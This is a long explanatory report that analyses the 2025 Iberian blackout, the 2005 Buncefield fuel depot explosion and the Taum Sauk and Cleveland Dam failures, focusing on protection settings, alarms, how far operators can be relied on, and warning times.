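An overvoltage relay protects a plant's equipment by disconnecting the plant when the voltage reaches a set level. Some relays act at once, and others act only if the voltage stays high for a second or so. This makes sense for the plant's owner, because a burnt-out transformer is expensive and slow to replace. On 28 April, the disconnections also removed equipment that had been holding the voltage down.

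The relays often measured a different voltage from the one that control room operators monitored. The transformer near Granada linked the 400 kV grid to a 220 kV network that collected power from several plants. Such transformers have adjustable settings, called taps, that change the ratio between the voltages on the two sides. Red Eléctrica infers that the owner had set the taps to support the voltage on the 220 kV side while the grid's voltage was low, and that the taps didn't move back quickly enough when the grid's voltage rose. The relay then measured an overvoltage on the 220 kV side while the voltage on the 400 kV side was normal.

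Red Eléctrica calls several of the disconnections inappropriate. Under a Spanish ministerial order, plants connected at 400 kV must withstand 440 kV for at least an hour, and up to 480 kV briefly. Some relays disconnected their plants below the required voltage or without the necessary delay. Red Eléctrica had a motive to blame the plants, but the panel also found that many protection settings departed from the rules or did not suit the grid.

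Correct settings would have helped only to a limited extent, because the rules left little margin between the highest permitted grid voltage and the voltage at which plants could disconnect. Spain allowed its grid to run at up to 435 kV at times, while the limit in Portugal was 420 kV. Spanish plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. When the grid ran at 435 kV, the margin was therefore either 5 kV or zero. The disconnection near Granada alone raised the local voltage by about 6 kV.

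Albustami and colleagues tested how much the relay delay matters. One of their models has 2,000 connection points and reproduces the mechanism of the blackout, though not the actual Spanish network. They cut the output of its renewable plants by 708 MW, the sum of the 500 and 208 MW that the real grid lost before the first large disconnection. With a one-second delay and no other intervention, 17 of 26 protected plants disconnected within two seconds. With a 0.16-second delay, 25 disconnected before the simulated grid collapsed.

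In the same model, all 26 plants stayed connected when the plants themselves absorbed about 330 MVAr more and the relays waited one second. The plants can provide this extra absorption about a tenth of a second after a command. The plants near Granada were absorbing half that amount when they disconnected.

Fast automatic controls may have only milliseconds to lower the voltage before a relay disconnects a plant. In a smaller model, a sudden loss of demand raised one plant's voltage above its relay setting, and the relay was due to act after 160 milliseconds. Plants that began to absorb more reactive power after 100 milliseconds brought the voltage down at about 132 milliseconds, 28 milliseconds before the relay would have acted. Without that response, ten plants disconnected. For relays that act in under 20 milliseconds, none of the controls in the study was fast enough in the worst cases,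 so the only protection was to keep the voltage lower beforehand or lengthen the relay's delay.

### Why load shedding worked as designed and still failed

Grids have an automatic last defence against a sudden loss of generation, called *load shedding*. If the frequency drops too far, relays disconnect some of the demand so that the remaining power plants can supply the rest. Spain's scheme began at 49.5 cycles a second by cutting off about 2,000 MW of pumps, which push water uphill to store energy. At 49 cycles a second, it started cutting off industrial customers and local distribution networks.

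The panel found that the load-shedding schemes in both countries performed as required. But the original problem was high voltage, and disconnecting demand raises the voltage, because the lines carry less current and absorb less reactive power. Red Eléctrica reports that load shedding spread the overvoltage to northern Spain, which had been less affected until then. More generators disconnected, the frequency fell further, and the relays shed more load.

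Load shedding also started late because it responds to frequency, which began to fall visibly only after about 2,000 MW of generation had been lost. By then the grid was within a second or two of losing synchronism with France. The scheme couldn't detect the voltage rise that had caused the generation loss, and changing its frequency thresholds wouldn't have fixed that.

Two other automatic controls made the shortage worse. The direct-current link to France was in constant-power mode, so it kept exporting 1,000 MW while the grid was running out of power. Load shedding can also disconnect rooftop solar panels along with the homes they supply, which removes generation the grid needs.

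In the first weeks after the blackout, public debate centred on *inertia*, the energy stored in heavy spinning generators, which slows a fall in frequency. Solar plants have almost none. According to Power Magazine, the panel's simulations show that Spain would have fallen out of step with the rest of Europe even with more inertia. Red Eléctrica had reached the same view nine months earlier. A slower fall in frequency gives load shedding more time, but load shedding raises the voltage, so the extra time is of little use when the voltage is already too high.

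### From milliseconds to hours

The equipment and decisions involved in the blackout had very different speeds. In their models, Albustami and colleagues assumed the times below for relays, fast controls and reactors. The other times come from Red Eléctrica.

| Equipment or action | Time |
| --- | --- |
| Overvoltage relay disconnects a plant | 0 to 1 second |
| STATCOM, an electronic device that absorbs or supplies reactive power, begins to respond | 0.02 seconds |
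| Power plant begins to change its reactive power | 0.1 seconds |
| Electronically controlled reactor begins to respond | 0.15 seconds |
| Operator connects an ordinary shunt reactor | 30 seconds |
| Newer renewable plant moves to a new schedule | 100 to 120 seconds |
| Gas plant starts | 1.5 to 2.5 hours |

A grid can rely on slow controls if it also has fast ones that hold the voltage while operators work out what to do. In Spain, conventional power plants were supposed to provide much of this fast control, but the panel found that several large ones had met their reactive-power targets less than 75% of the time. The rules set no response time, and owners paid no penalty for falling short. That left operators using manually switched reactors to deal with changes that took seconds.

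Rescheduling also left operators little time to respond. A change of output spread over 100 seconds is slow for a relay, but a person has to notice the voltage rise, choose a reactor and connect it. Red Eléctrica proposed a fixed ramp of ten minutes. If the 500 MW reduction had taken ten minutes instead of 48 seconds, it would have raised the voltage about a twelfth as fast, and the operators could have connected reactors during the ramp.

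### Would faster switching alone have prevented the blackout?

The panel recommends that grid operators automate their shunt reactors. Automatic reactors might have prevented the blackout on 28 April, since more than 40% of the reactor capacity was unused.

The 19 seconds between the first two large disconnections are the best evidence for this view. The grid had just lost 165 MVAr of absorption near Granada. Red Eléctrica describes the voltage at one Badajoz substation as nearly steady during the interval, so the cascade could still have been stopped. An automatic controller could have connected a reactor of about 165 MVAr within seconds and brought the voltage part of the way back.

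But the controller would have done nothing near Granada if it had been set to respond at the official limit of 435 kV. The voltage there was 418 kV before the disconnection and 424 kV afterward. To act at that point, the controller would have had to respond to a lower voltage, the speed of the rise or the disconnection itself. A fast switch set to the official limit would probably have come on only when plants were already disconnecting in groups.

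According to Power Magazine, the panel's simulations show that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Reactors already connected at 12:32 would have counted toward such a reserve, however slowly someone had switched them on. The panel thought that only dynamic control, from equipment that adjusts continuously, such as generators and STATCOMs, could have limited the voltage in the last 38 seconds. An ordinary reactor adds one large block of absorption and then can't adjust as the voltage changes.

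Too much absorption is also dangerous. When Albustami and colleagues applied a single fixed response to every disturbance in the 2,000-point model, it kept the plants connected, but after some of the milder disturbances it pulled the voltage in places down to 39% of normal. With their smallest sufficient responses, an extra delay of 20 to 80 milliseconds let at least one plant disconnect in 11 of 14 cases. In five of 21 longer simulations of these responses, plants disconnected after the two seconds for which the response had been calculated.

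Faster switching would have improved the odds of preventing the blackout, and with a well-chosen trigger it might have been enough. The evidence doesn't show that speed alone would have been sufficient. More reactive power absorption in place before 12:32, or wind and solar plants that responded to the voltage, would have been more reliable, because neither required a person or an automated system to recognise the danger in the last minute.

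### What the panel and the grid operator asked for

Besides automatic reactors, the panel wants renewable plants to control voltage actively wherever possible. It also recommends that Spain keep its 400 kV grid between 380 and 420 kV, as most of Europe does. This would again leave at least 15 kV between the top of the operating range and the level at which plants may disconnect. The panel further recommends checks on relay settings and defence plans that respond to rapid changes in voltage as well as frequency. Enlit reports that it also asked for suitable alarm settings, which would give operators the warning they lacked at 12:32.

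Red Eléctrica had made its own proposals in June 2025, asking for rules that require every plant capable of controlling voltage to do so, with penalties for those that don't, and for more equipment that works continuously, such as STATCOMs. An operating procedure update that it wanted had been awaiting approval since 2021.

The panel says that the technology needed to carry out its recommendations already exists, but the recommendations are voluntary, and checking whether anyone follows them is outside its mandate. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* argues that the conditions that day were challenging but should not have been unexpected or unmanageable. The panel's findings lend this some support. The panel noted that the root causes closely resembled those of a 2024 grid incident in southeast Europe, and two of its recommendations are amended versions of ones from the investigation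 of that incident.

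## The Buncefield tank overflow and the rules for relying on a plant operator

The Spanish grid operators had about a minute between the start of the rapid voltage rise and the first large disconnection. At the Buncefield fuel depot in Hertfordshire, England, supervisors had two and a half hours to stop a petrol tank from overflowing, but no alarm sounded. The tank overflowed early on Sunday 11 December 2005 and the vapour exploded, injuring more than 40 people and starting a fire that burned for five days. Nobody died, partly because the neighbouring industrial estate was quiet at that hour on a Sunday.

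### Two and a half hours without an alarm

The main times come from *Buncefield* (2011). The COMAH Competent Authority, which regulates major industrial hazards in Britain, published it after the criminal trials ended.

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 18:50, Saturday | Petrol from a pipeline starts to flow into Tank 912 |
| 03:05, Sunday | The level reading stops rising, but the tank keeps filling |
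| By 05:37 | Petrol spills from vents in the tank's roof |
| 06:01 | Someone presses the fire alarm button, and the vapour explodes almost immediately |

Process Engineering's *Buncefield blast linked to faulty filling controls* (2006) gives the investigators' early estimate that the tank was full by 05:20. Either way, the supervisors had more than two hours. Petrol was arriving at about 550 cubic metres an hour, so the tank took in about 1,400 cubic metres between 03:05 and 05:37. That is nearly a quarter of its capacity, so the gauge probably stuck when the tank was about three-quarters full.

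The tank's three high-level alarms all used the stuck gauge, whose reading stayed below their settings. A separate high-level switch should have sounded another alarm and closed the valves on the incoming pipelines. This switch worked only while its test lever was horizontal, and a padlock was supposed to hold the lever in place. The contractor's staff apparently thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering, and left it off. Without it, a routine test could leave the lever down and the switch disabled.

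The supervisors might have noticed that the reading had stopped rising, but the control room made this difficult. The gauging system had only one screen, which could show only one tank in full at a time, and the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of four others. The supervisors had no display of the flow in the pipeline filling the tank. They had also become confused about which pipeline was filling which tank, partly because of a poor shift handover. They normally let a tank fill until an alarm sounded.

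Later versions of the gauging system could sound an alarm when the level didn't match the filling data. If such an alarm had sounded 15 minutes after the gauge stuck, the supervisors would still have had 137 minutes before the overflow. They could have stopped the flow in a small part of that time by telephoning another terminal or using a manual call point on the site next door. Their screen also showed a red emergency stop button, but nobody had ever connected it, and several supervisors didn't know this.

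People at the depot had an even longer warning that the gauge was unreliable. It had stuck 14 times since the tank returned to service on 31 August, about once a week. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle. At other times they called the contractor, who never properly identified the cause. The supervisors didn't enter these faults in the defect log, so the operations manager didn't know how often the gauge failed. As at Fort Totten, people kept treating the symptom of a dangerous fault without finding out what it meant.

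### The 24 minutes after the overflow

After petrol began spilling, the supervisors still had a chance to limit the harm. More than 250,000 litres escaped before the explosion. Security cameras recorded white vapour around the tank soon after the overflow began, and the cloud grew to about 360 metres across. Tanker drivers waiting to load and members of the public noticed it and alerted staff.

It is unclear how late someone could have stopped the flow and still prevented the explosion. British regulators and industry drew up new standards after the accident through the Process Safety Leadership Group (PSLG). The group's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009) explains that in very light wind, a large cloud can remain explosive for some time after the overflow has stopped. The air at Buncefield was still. Closing the valves at 05:55 would have made the cloud smaller,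 but it could still have exploded at 06:01.

Even a correct response can be dangerous at this stage. Pressing the fire alarm button started the firewater pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud. PSLG also notes that procedures often send operators to investigate a suspected leak, which could put more people inside the vapour when it ignites. Operators can smell petrol, but they can't easily tell from the smell which tank is leaking. A plant should therefore try to stop the filling before the tank is full, and rely as little as possible on what operators can do in the minutes after an overflow.

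### How plants count an operator as a safeguard

Many plants decide how much to rely on operators by using *layer-of-protection analysis*. Analysts first estimate how often something will start an accident, such as a gauge sticking while a tank fills. They then multiply that frequency by the chance that each safeguard fails when needed:

Accident frequency = frequency of the initial failure × P₁ × P₂ × …

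Suppose a gauge fails dangerously once in ten years, an operator misses one alarm in ten, and an automatic shutdown fails one time in a hundred. The estimated frequency of an overflow is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year, or once in 10,000 years. Engineers would say that the operator provides a risk reduction factor of 10 and the shutdown a factor of 100.

The multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. Buncefield's three gauge alarms all relied on the same gauge, so none of them reduced the risk when it stuck, although an analyst who gave each alarm a factor of 10 would have calculated a thousandfold reduction. PSLG therefore doesn't let analysts count an alarm that relies on the gauge whose failure started the problem. They also can't count an alarm if it relies on a valve that has already failed to close, or if too little time remains to stop the transfer safely.

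The same principle applies to people. *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) rules out counting on an operator to correct his own mistake, because whatever caused it, such as fatigue or bad instructions, may still be affecting him when the alarm sounds.

In Britain, Health and Safety Executive (HSE) guidance usually lets a plant claim that an alarm and the operator's response together reduce risk by a factor of up to 10 (*Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions in the Chemical, Oil & Gas*, last updated in 2020). A plant that claims more must treat the whole arrangement, including the operator, as a safety instrumented system, which brings it under the stricter standard IEC 61511. *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013) found that some companies gave alarms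 no credit, while others allowed a factor of 100.

### How many minutes are enough?

The recommended minimum response time varies. Akintoye and Harrow cite a 2007 guideline from EEMUA, a British association of equipment users, which recommends at least 20 to 30 minutes for an alarm that counts as a safety layer. Bridges and colleagues ask for more than ten minutes if the operator has to go out into the plant, or more than five if he can do everything from the control room. They also usually want the time allowed for a response to be no more than half the process safety time. An alarm that gives the operator 12 minutes could therefore count as a safety layer at one company and not at another.

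To see how these limits work, suppose a tank like the one at Buncefield has a working alarm, which sounds when there is room for another 200 cubic metres. The supervisor takes one minute to notice the alarm and ten to work out which pipeline is responsible, which is the time Bridges and colleagues allow for a decision requiring diagnosis. He then spends three minutes telephoning another terminal, and the valves take five minutes to close. The total is 19 minutes. All the times except the ten minutes for diagnosis are assumptions, although the official report says that closing the valves at Buncefield might have taken several minutes.

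Shortly before the explosion, the flow in the pipeline rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour, and nobody told the supervisors.

| | 550 m³ an hour | 900 m³ an hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time from alarm to overflow | 21.8 minutes | 13.3 minutes |
| Time to stop the flow | 19 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Margin | 2.8 minutes | −5.7 minutes |

At the lower rate, the supervisor stops the flow just in time, and the alarm meets the bottom of EEMUA's range. At the higher rate, the same response is almost six minutes late. An analyst who used the usual flow would have approved an alarm that gave the supervisor too little time on the night of the accident.

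Even at the lower flow, the alarm fails the rule that a response may take only half the available time. A 19-minute response would need 38 minutes between the alarm and the overflow, so the alarm would have to sound with 350 cubic metres of space left, or 570 at the higher flow. That is 6% to 10% of the capacity of Tank 912. An early alarm reduces the space a depot can use for storage, and Buncefield was short of space. Its throughput had increased fourfold since the late 1960s, and supervisors sometimes deliberately filled tanks past the "high" alarm, and occasionally past the "high-high" one.

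### When the shutdown has to be automatic

With an automatic shutdown, or trip, nobody has to notice the problem, decide what to do or make the telephone call. In the example, only the five minutes for closing the valves remain. At the higher rate, 75 cubic metres flow into the tank in that time, so a trip set 100 cubic metres below the overflow point would stop the flow with more than a minute and a half to spare.

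An alarm can still warn the operator before the trip, but he then has only the time between the two settings to respond. With the alarm at 200 cubic metres and the trip at 100, the supervisor has 11 minutes at the lower flow. He will probably be too slow, but the result is an interrupted delivery instead of an explosion.

Some faults develop too fast for an alarm to count as a safety layer. Akintoye and Harrow simulated three faults in a column that separates the ingredients of a plastic. One was the compressor fault described near the beginning. In another, a blocked outlet made the pressure climb from 0.6 bar above atmospheric to the design limit of 5.3 bar, with the alarm set at 0.9 bar. In the third, the liquid at the bottom drained away until vapour could escape through the outlet. All three left operators well under 20 minutes to respond after the alarm, so the engineers ruled out an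 alarm as a safety layer for any of them.

British regulators went further for petrol tanks, even though these fill slowly enough that an operator often has time to respond. PSLG reproduces the Buncefield investigation's recommendation that such tanks have automatic overfill protection, physically and electrically separate from the level gauge. The receiving depot must also be able to stop a delivery without relying on a phone call. The COMAH Competent Authority repeats a lesson from the Baker report on the 2005 Texas City refinery explosion, that protection systems should not rely on operators responding to alarms.

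Bridges and colleagues disagree with companies that refuse to count operators, because a person can recognise a false alarm and avoid an unnecessary shutdown, and because instruments fail too. Buncefield's automatic shutdown, for example, didn't work. PSLG's rules allow for such failures by limiting an automatic system that doesn't meet IEC 61511 to a factor of at most 10, the same as an operator. Regular tests of the system are especially important because a high-level switch may sit unused for years, and a fault in it can stay hidden until somebody tests it or the tank overfills.

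But the first point is weaker for a petrol tank than for a complicated chemical process. A false trip at a depot interrupts a delivery but leaves the pipeline stopped, which is a safe state. The interruption still costs money. Staff at Buncefield believed their company might have to pay a penalty if it slowed or stopped the pipeline that fed Tank 912. An operator who can override or delay a shutdown feels this financial pressure at the worst time, whereas designers can consider it calmly when they choose the trip setting.

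### Does an operator's response deserve a factor of ten?

A factor of 10 means that the operator responds correctly and in time at least nine times out of ten. Bridges and colleagues report the best direct evidence that operators can do this, from drills at three companies in Malaysia, Canada and the United States. A supervisor or engineer handed a randomly chosen operator a card naming a critical alarm, then timed the response. The companies ran 98 drills on 12 different alarms. Average response times ranged from 2.2 to 7.0 minutes, against limits of 10 to 30 minutes, and no operator failed.

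If every drill had the same chance of failure, the 98 successes together show that this chance is very probably below about 3%. The evidence for any single alarm is much weaker, because each had only 5 to 12 drills. Ten successes in a row would not be surprising even if operators failed one time in five. The companies think it is fair to pool the results because operators respond to different alarms in much the same way. That seems reasonable for alarms with similar procedures, but less so for an alarm that is unusually hard to interpret.

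The averages also don't show how many responses were slow. For the alarm with the slowest responses, operators took 7.0 minutes on average, with a limit of 15. If response times varied as much as in the first worked example, about 9% of responses would exceed the limit. Slow responses alone would then nearly reach the permitted failure rate of one in ten, before counting missed alarms or wrong actions. Even with 9% of responses too slow, ten drills would have about a 40% chance of showing no failures.

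The bigger limitation is that the operators didn't have to notice anything, because they read on the card which alarm had supposedly sounded. The drills therefore measured only the decision and the action. Bridges and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that drill results may need adjusting for the stress of a real event. The operators also handled only one alarm at a time. Such a drill would have shown that the Buncefield supervisors knew how to stop a pipeline, but their problem was that no alarm sounded.

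Nuclear research gives more cautious estimates. Bridges and colleagues cite figures from 1983 suggesting that control-room staff at a nuclear plant have a 90% chance of a correct diagnosis if they have at least ten minutes, and 99% if they have 40. If that is right, the chance of a wrong diagnosis at ten minutes takes up the entire one-in-ten allowance for failure, leaving none for a missed alarm or a jammed valve. The companies that allowed a factor of 100 would need to give their operators 40 minutes for diagnosis alone. Operators should do better with simple alarms that have obvious remedies, so a plant should choose those.

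The figures also cast doubt on the five-minute minimum that Bridges and colleagues allow in a control room. Their method sets aside five minutes for the decision alone, even for an unambiguous alarm in a simple plant. With a limit of six minutes, the operator would have one minute to notice the alarm and act. They do require further evidence, either a calculation or drills, when the limit is under 15 minutes, so few alarms should have a limit close to five minutes.

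Their calculation shows how quickly ordinary working conditions can use up the credit. It starts from an error rate of 0.0008 for a task someone practises almost every working day, then multiplies it by a factor for less practice and further factors for poor conditions. If n is the number of times a year an operator practises the response or does it for real, the practice factor is

(250 / n)^0.6 + 0.4 × (n / 1000)²

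Someone who practises once a year has a practice factor of about 27, which raises the error rate to 2.2%. Slight fatigue, which the authors consider normal in the process industry, doubles it to 4.4%. If two people must also coordinate without standard rules for spoken messages, which the authors also consider normal, the rate triples to about 13%, too high for the operator to be given any credit.

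The Buncefield supervisors would have done worse, because they worked 12-hour shifts and with overtime sometimes reached 84 hours in seven days. The method multiplies the error rate by 20 for anyone working more than 80 hours a week, so even with annual practice and no other problems, such a supervisor would fail about 44% of the time. That figure is only a rough guide, since the multipliers are simplified from a nuclear method and adjusted with the consultants' own data. But it would still be hard to defend an unadjusted factor of 10 for a supervisor at the end of an 84-hour week.

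In practice, analysts have often underestimated the chance of human error. Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009), in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, examined in detail seven studies that operators of fuel sites had submitted after Buncefield. Human factors dominated some of the estimates in every study, and most studies used some data that were inappropriate or very uncertain. Some split an initial failure into several smaller errors and multiplied their probabilities as if they were independent. With this method, if four checks each fail one time in ten, the calculated chance of all four failing is one in 10,000, even if the same tired supervisor does all four and could skip them together.

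PSLG's list of common failings in such studies includes human error probabilities that were "too optimistic" and counting the benefit of human checks twice. These criticisms come from reading the studies, so they don't show how often operators at those sites failed. Most of the consultants who did the studies recommended automatic protection anyway, which Chambers and colleagues thought sensible given the problems they had found.

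### Several alarms at once

Layer-of-protection analysis usually considers one accident at a time, with one alarm and an operator free to deal with it. But a serious fault may set off many alarms at once, and engineers call it an alarm flood when they arrive faster than an operator can read and act on them. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* considers floods and frequent nuisance alarms, among other problems, when judging how far a plant can depend on its operators. Akintoye and Harrow name the Milford Haven refinery explosion in Wales, Buncefield and Texas City as the kind of disaster that can follow when alarms fail as a layer of protection.

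The drill results show that as few as three simultaneous alarms can overload an operator. At one of the three companies, operators took an average of 5.1 minutes to deal with a high level in an ammonia column, 4.9 minutes for a low temperature at a compressor and 7.0 minutes for a low level in a drum. The limit for each was 15 minutes, and every operator met it when handling one alarm at a time. If all three alarms sounded together and one operator dealt with them in that order, taking the average time for each, he would finish the third after 17 minutes, two minutes over its limit.

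He might do better if a colleague helped or if one action cleared several alarms, but he might do worse because choosing which alarm to deal with first takes time and wasn't part of the drills. The analyst would have given each of the three responses a factor of 10, which assumes a one-in-ten chance of failure. During the flood, the third response is almost certain to fail unless someone helps, even if the operator does everything correctly.

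A plant can check whether an operator would have time to respond to all the alarms that a single fault, such as a power failure or the loss of cooling water, would trigger. It does this by adding up the response times and comparing the total with the shortest time limits. If the total is too long, automating the fastest responses gives the operator more time for the others. Removing nuisance alarms, such as most of the Washington Metro's 8,000 alarms a week, also helps.

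## The Taum Sauk and Cleveland Dam failures

Early on 14 December 2005, a false level reading caused a mountaintop reservoir at the Taum Sauk power plant in Missouri to overfill, as another had caused a tank to overfill at Buncefield three days before. Water ran over the dam and washed part of it away. At Cleveland Dam in North Vancouver, on 1 October 2020, a programming error opened a gate and sent a surge down the river, killing two of the people fishing there.

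When a dam releases water by accident, the people in danger may be kilometres from anyone who can stop it. They depend on the *downstream warning time*, the time between hearing a warning and the arrival of the water:

Warning time = travel time of the water − time to notice the release − time to pass on the warning

The water can arrive before the warning. Even if the warning comes first, it helps only if it leaves people enough time to get out of the way.

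### A reservoir with no spillway

Taum Sauk is a pumped-storage plant. At night, when the grid has power to spare, it pumps water up to a reservoir, and by day the water runs back down through the same machines to generate electricity. The dam was a ring of loose rock about two kilometres around, with a concrete wall 10 feet (3 metres) high along the top. No river flows into the reservoir, so its designers left out a spillway, the channel that carries off excess water at most dams. They relied on level controls to switch off the pumps.

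The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates hydroelectric dams, investigated the failure. According to FERC's *Report of Findings on the Overtopping and Embankment Breach* (2006), operators ran the plant remotely from Osage, another dam owned by the utility Ameren. Pumping usually ended between 5:00 and 6:30 a.m., but staff at Taum Sauk started at 7:00, so the reservoir normally reached its highest level when nobody was there to see it.

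The rock had settled one to two feet since the 1960s, and the wall had sunk unevenly with it. Ameren used to keep the water at least two feet below the lowest part of the wall. After it installed a waterproof liner and new instruments in 2004, it filled the reservoir to within one foot.

### How the level sensors came loose

The new sensors sat in plastic pipes that ran down the inner slope of the dam. They measured the pressure of the water above them, and a computer converted the pressure to a water level. In *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach*, an independent panel's report, Hendron, Ehasz and Paul (2006) explain that Ameren hung the pipes from steel cables because bolting them to the concrete would have pierced the liner. When the fastenings failed, the pipes bowed sideways and pulled the sensors up the slope. The sensors then had less water above them, so the computer reported a level that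 was too low.

Ameren knew of the problem several weeks before the dam failed. On 25 September 2005, workers saw wind-driven waves pouring over the wall. Two days later the plant superintendent found that the gauge readings were too low, and staff added 0.4 feet to them in the software. In early October staff discovered that the pipes had bent, and lowered the level at which the last pump would stop from 1,596 to 1,594 feet above sea level. The superintendent warned at least ten colleagues by email that the broken gauges could cause an overflow, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Documents show Ameren's new dam safety chief didn't report problems*. By late November the company had the materials for a repair but couldn't get a diver, and it put the work off until spring. It didn't tell FERC about any of this until after the dam failed.

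The lowest part of the wall stood at 1,597 feet. With the new setting, the readings could be almost three feet too low before the reservoir overflowed. That margin must have looked ample when the known error was less than half a foot, but the error grows faster than the bow in the pipes. FERC calculated that a five-foot bow in a 100-foot length of pipe raises the sensors by 0.44 feet, while a 15-foot bow raises them by 3.63 feet, about eight times as much. The superintendent had estimated the bow at five feet or more in October, and nothing held the pipes in that position. On the night of the failure, the readings were about four feet too low.

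Ameren dropped a sensor that disagreed with the other two and averaged the readings of the remaining pair. Those two sensors were in the same pipe, so they rose together, and averaging their readings did not reduce the error.

### Backup probes above the top of the wall

Two backup probes were supposed to stop the pumps when water touched them. Ameren had moved them after installation, apparently to avoid false trips. The table gives their heights relative to the lowest point of the wall, calculated from FERC's figures.

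| | Lower probe | Upper probe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original setting, November 2004 | 12 inches below | 9½ inches below |
| Drawing of December 2004 | 3½ inches below | 1 inch below |
| As found, September 2005 | 5 inches above | 8 inches above |

Staff had measured the probes' height on 30 September and found them seven and four inches below the top of the wall. But they measured from the section of wall beside the instruments, which was a foot higher than the lowest section. Water could therefore spill over the lowest section without touching either probe.

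An engineer had weakened the backup further with two software changes. He added a 60-second delay, again to prevent false trips, and required both probes to be wet before the pumps would stop. The second change was meant for a similar pair of probes that guarded against low water, and he later guessed that he had applied it to the high-water pair for consistency.

On 14 December the water peaked about 8½ inches above the lowest point of the wall. It covered the lower probe but never registered on the upper one, so pumping continued. The dam might have survived if the lower probe alone had been enough to stop the pumping. That probe was at almost the same height as the wall in the section that collapsed, so pumping would have stopped just as water began to spill there. But water would already have been running over lower sections for several minutes, and waves about half a foot high could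 have carried more over the wall.

### The night of the failure

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 22:33, 13 December | Pumping begins |
| 23:20 | The level reading drops 1.5 feet in a minute, with both pumps running |
| 04:43, 14 December | One pump stops and the other continues |
| About 04:55 | Water reaches the lowest point of the wall |
| 05:15 to 05:16 | The dam begins to fail, and the last pump stops |
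| About 05:23 | The outflow peaks |
| 05:38 | The remote operator logs abnormal readings |
| 05:40 | The operator phones the plant superintendent |
| 05:41 | A motorist reports water on the road |

The clearest warning came at 23:20, when the reading fell by a foot and a half, which was impossible while two pumps were filling the reservoir. FERC thinks several fastenings may have come loose at that moment. Over the next 20 minutes the reading rose by about one foot, when the pumps should have raised the water by three. The software stored these readings but had no alarm for implausible rates of change.

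People had five hours and 35 minutes to act between that drop and the water reaching the top of the wall. Nearly all of that was spare time, because the operator could have stopped the pumps by remote control. As at Buncefield, no alarm sounded during that time.

Little time remained once water was running over the wall. It fell 10 feet onto the loose rock, reaching about 25 feet a second, and dug away the material supporting the wall. FERC puts the time from overtopping to breach at about 21 minutes, while Ameren's summary of its own consultants' study gives 10 to 13 minutes. The two estimates nearly agree if the consultants were timing the section that collapsed, where the wall was nearly five inches higher than at its lowest point. At the rate one pump raised the water, spilling would have begun there at about 05:01, about 14 minutes before the breach.

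The September overflow gives a rough idea of how long a response could take. A worker saw the waves, went to the plant and phoned the operator at Osage, who checked with the superintendent before starting a generator to lower the water. The superintendent thought this might have taken about 30 minutes, but he wasn't sure. A response that slow would have been too late on 14 December, even if somebody had been standing on the dam when the water came over. An operator with a reliable alarm could have responded much faster, since the pump could be stopped without visiting the dam. To prevent the breach, though, the operator would still have had to stop the pump some minutes beforehand, because water above the top of the wall would have kept spilling after the pump stopped.

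A stronger dam would have left more time. Hendron and colleagues mention that pumping also overtopped Cabin Creek Dam in Colorado, designed at about the same time, but that dam didn't fail. Its builders had compacted the rock in thin layers, and its normal water level was six feet below the top of the rock. At Taum Sauk, the water routinely stood six to eight feet up the concrete wall, which the panel calls unprecedented for a dam of this kind.

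### The flood arrived before the warning

The reservoir lost about 4,300 acre-feet of water (5.3 million cubic metres) in around 25 minutes. The flood swept vehicles off a nearby road and tore a state park superintendent's house off its foundations with him, his wife and their three small children inside. Everyone survived, although the children needed hospital treatment. The park's campground is full in the warmer months, but it was nearly empty when the flood came before dawn in December.

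Ameren had an emergency plan, with a breach scenario that was much slower and smaller than the real one.

| | Emergency plan | 14 December 2005 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sign of trouble before the wall fails | 30 minutes of growing leakage | About 21 minutes of overtopping, which nobody saw |
| Time for the breach to reach full size | 3 hours | 20 minutes |
| Peak flow | 850 m³ a second | 7,700 m³ a second |

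The plan assumed that the first water would need about 15 minutes to reach the valley floor. The real flood took no longer than that, because by 05:30 it had damaged a river gauge there. The remote operator noticed something wrong 22 minutes after the breach, when alarms indicated that the reservoir was too low. By then it was nearly empty. The plant superintendent began phoning the people on his emergency list at about 06:00, another 22 minutes later. The warning time for the family in the park was therefore

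15 − 22 − 22 = −29 minutes.

The superintendent did call the house and got no answer.

The readings would have justified an alarm much sooner. Although they were too low, they fell by 12 feet between 05:16 and 05:20, a drop that normally takes over an hour with both generators running. If an alarm had automatically set off a siren at 05:20, people in the valley would have had at most ten minutes. That is little time to wake a family and get them uphill, but it might have been enough for campers who knew the way.

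Confusion could have delayed the response further. Ameren had scheduled its annual emergency drill for that day, and the dispatcher who took the motorist's call asked the county sheriff if it was part of the exercise. The sheriff said it couldn't be, given the hour. He later told FERC that the earlier drills had helped, but he recommended a siren or an automatic calling system, mainly because of the campground.

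People farther away had more time. The National Weather Service issued its first flood warning at 06:27, more than an hour after the breach. By then most of the water was collecting behind a second dam in the valley. The reservoir there had been nearly empty because the plant had pumped water out of it overnight. In Lesterville, the nearest town downstream, the river rose about two feet and stayed within its banks.

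### The gate at Cleveland Dam

Cleveland Dam has a drum gate, a barrier at the top of the spillway that lowers to let water into the Capilano River. On 1 October 2020, workers had locked the gate in place during a maintenance project. When the gate came back into operation, it went past the position they had set and kept opening. Metro Vancouver, the regional authority that owns the dam, said the clearest contributing factor was human error in programming the gate's control system. It later dismissed three workers.

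The most detailed clock comes from an internal email published by Bob Mackin on the news site theBreaker.news.

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 1:21 pm | The gate re-engages and runs past its set point |
| 1:46 | The gate is fully open |
| 1:52 | Staff start closing it manually |
| 2:08 | The gate is closed |

The engineering case study *Cleveland Dam (British Columbia, 2020)* says the gate began to lower unexpectedly at or a few minutes before 1:40. The other account's time of 1:21 could also be right if the gate started moving then as intended and passed its set point later, but neither account confirms this. Depending on the start time, staff took between 12 and 31 minutes to start closing the gate, and another 16 to finish.

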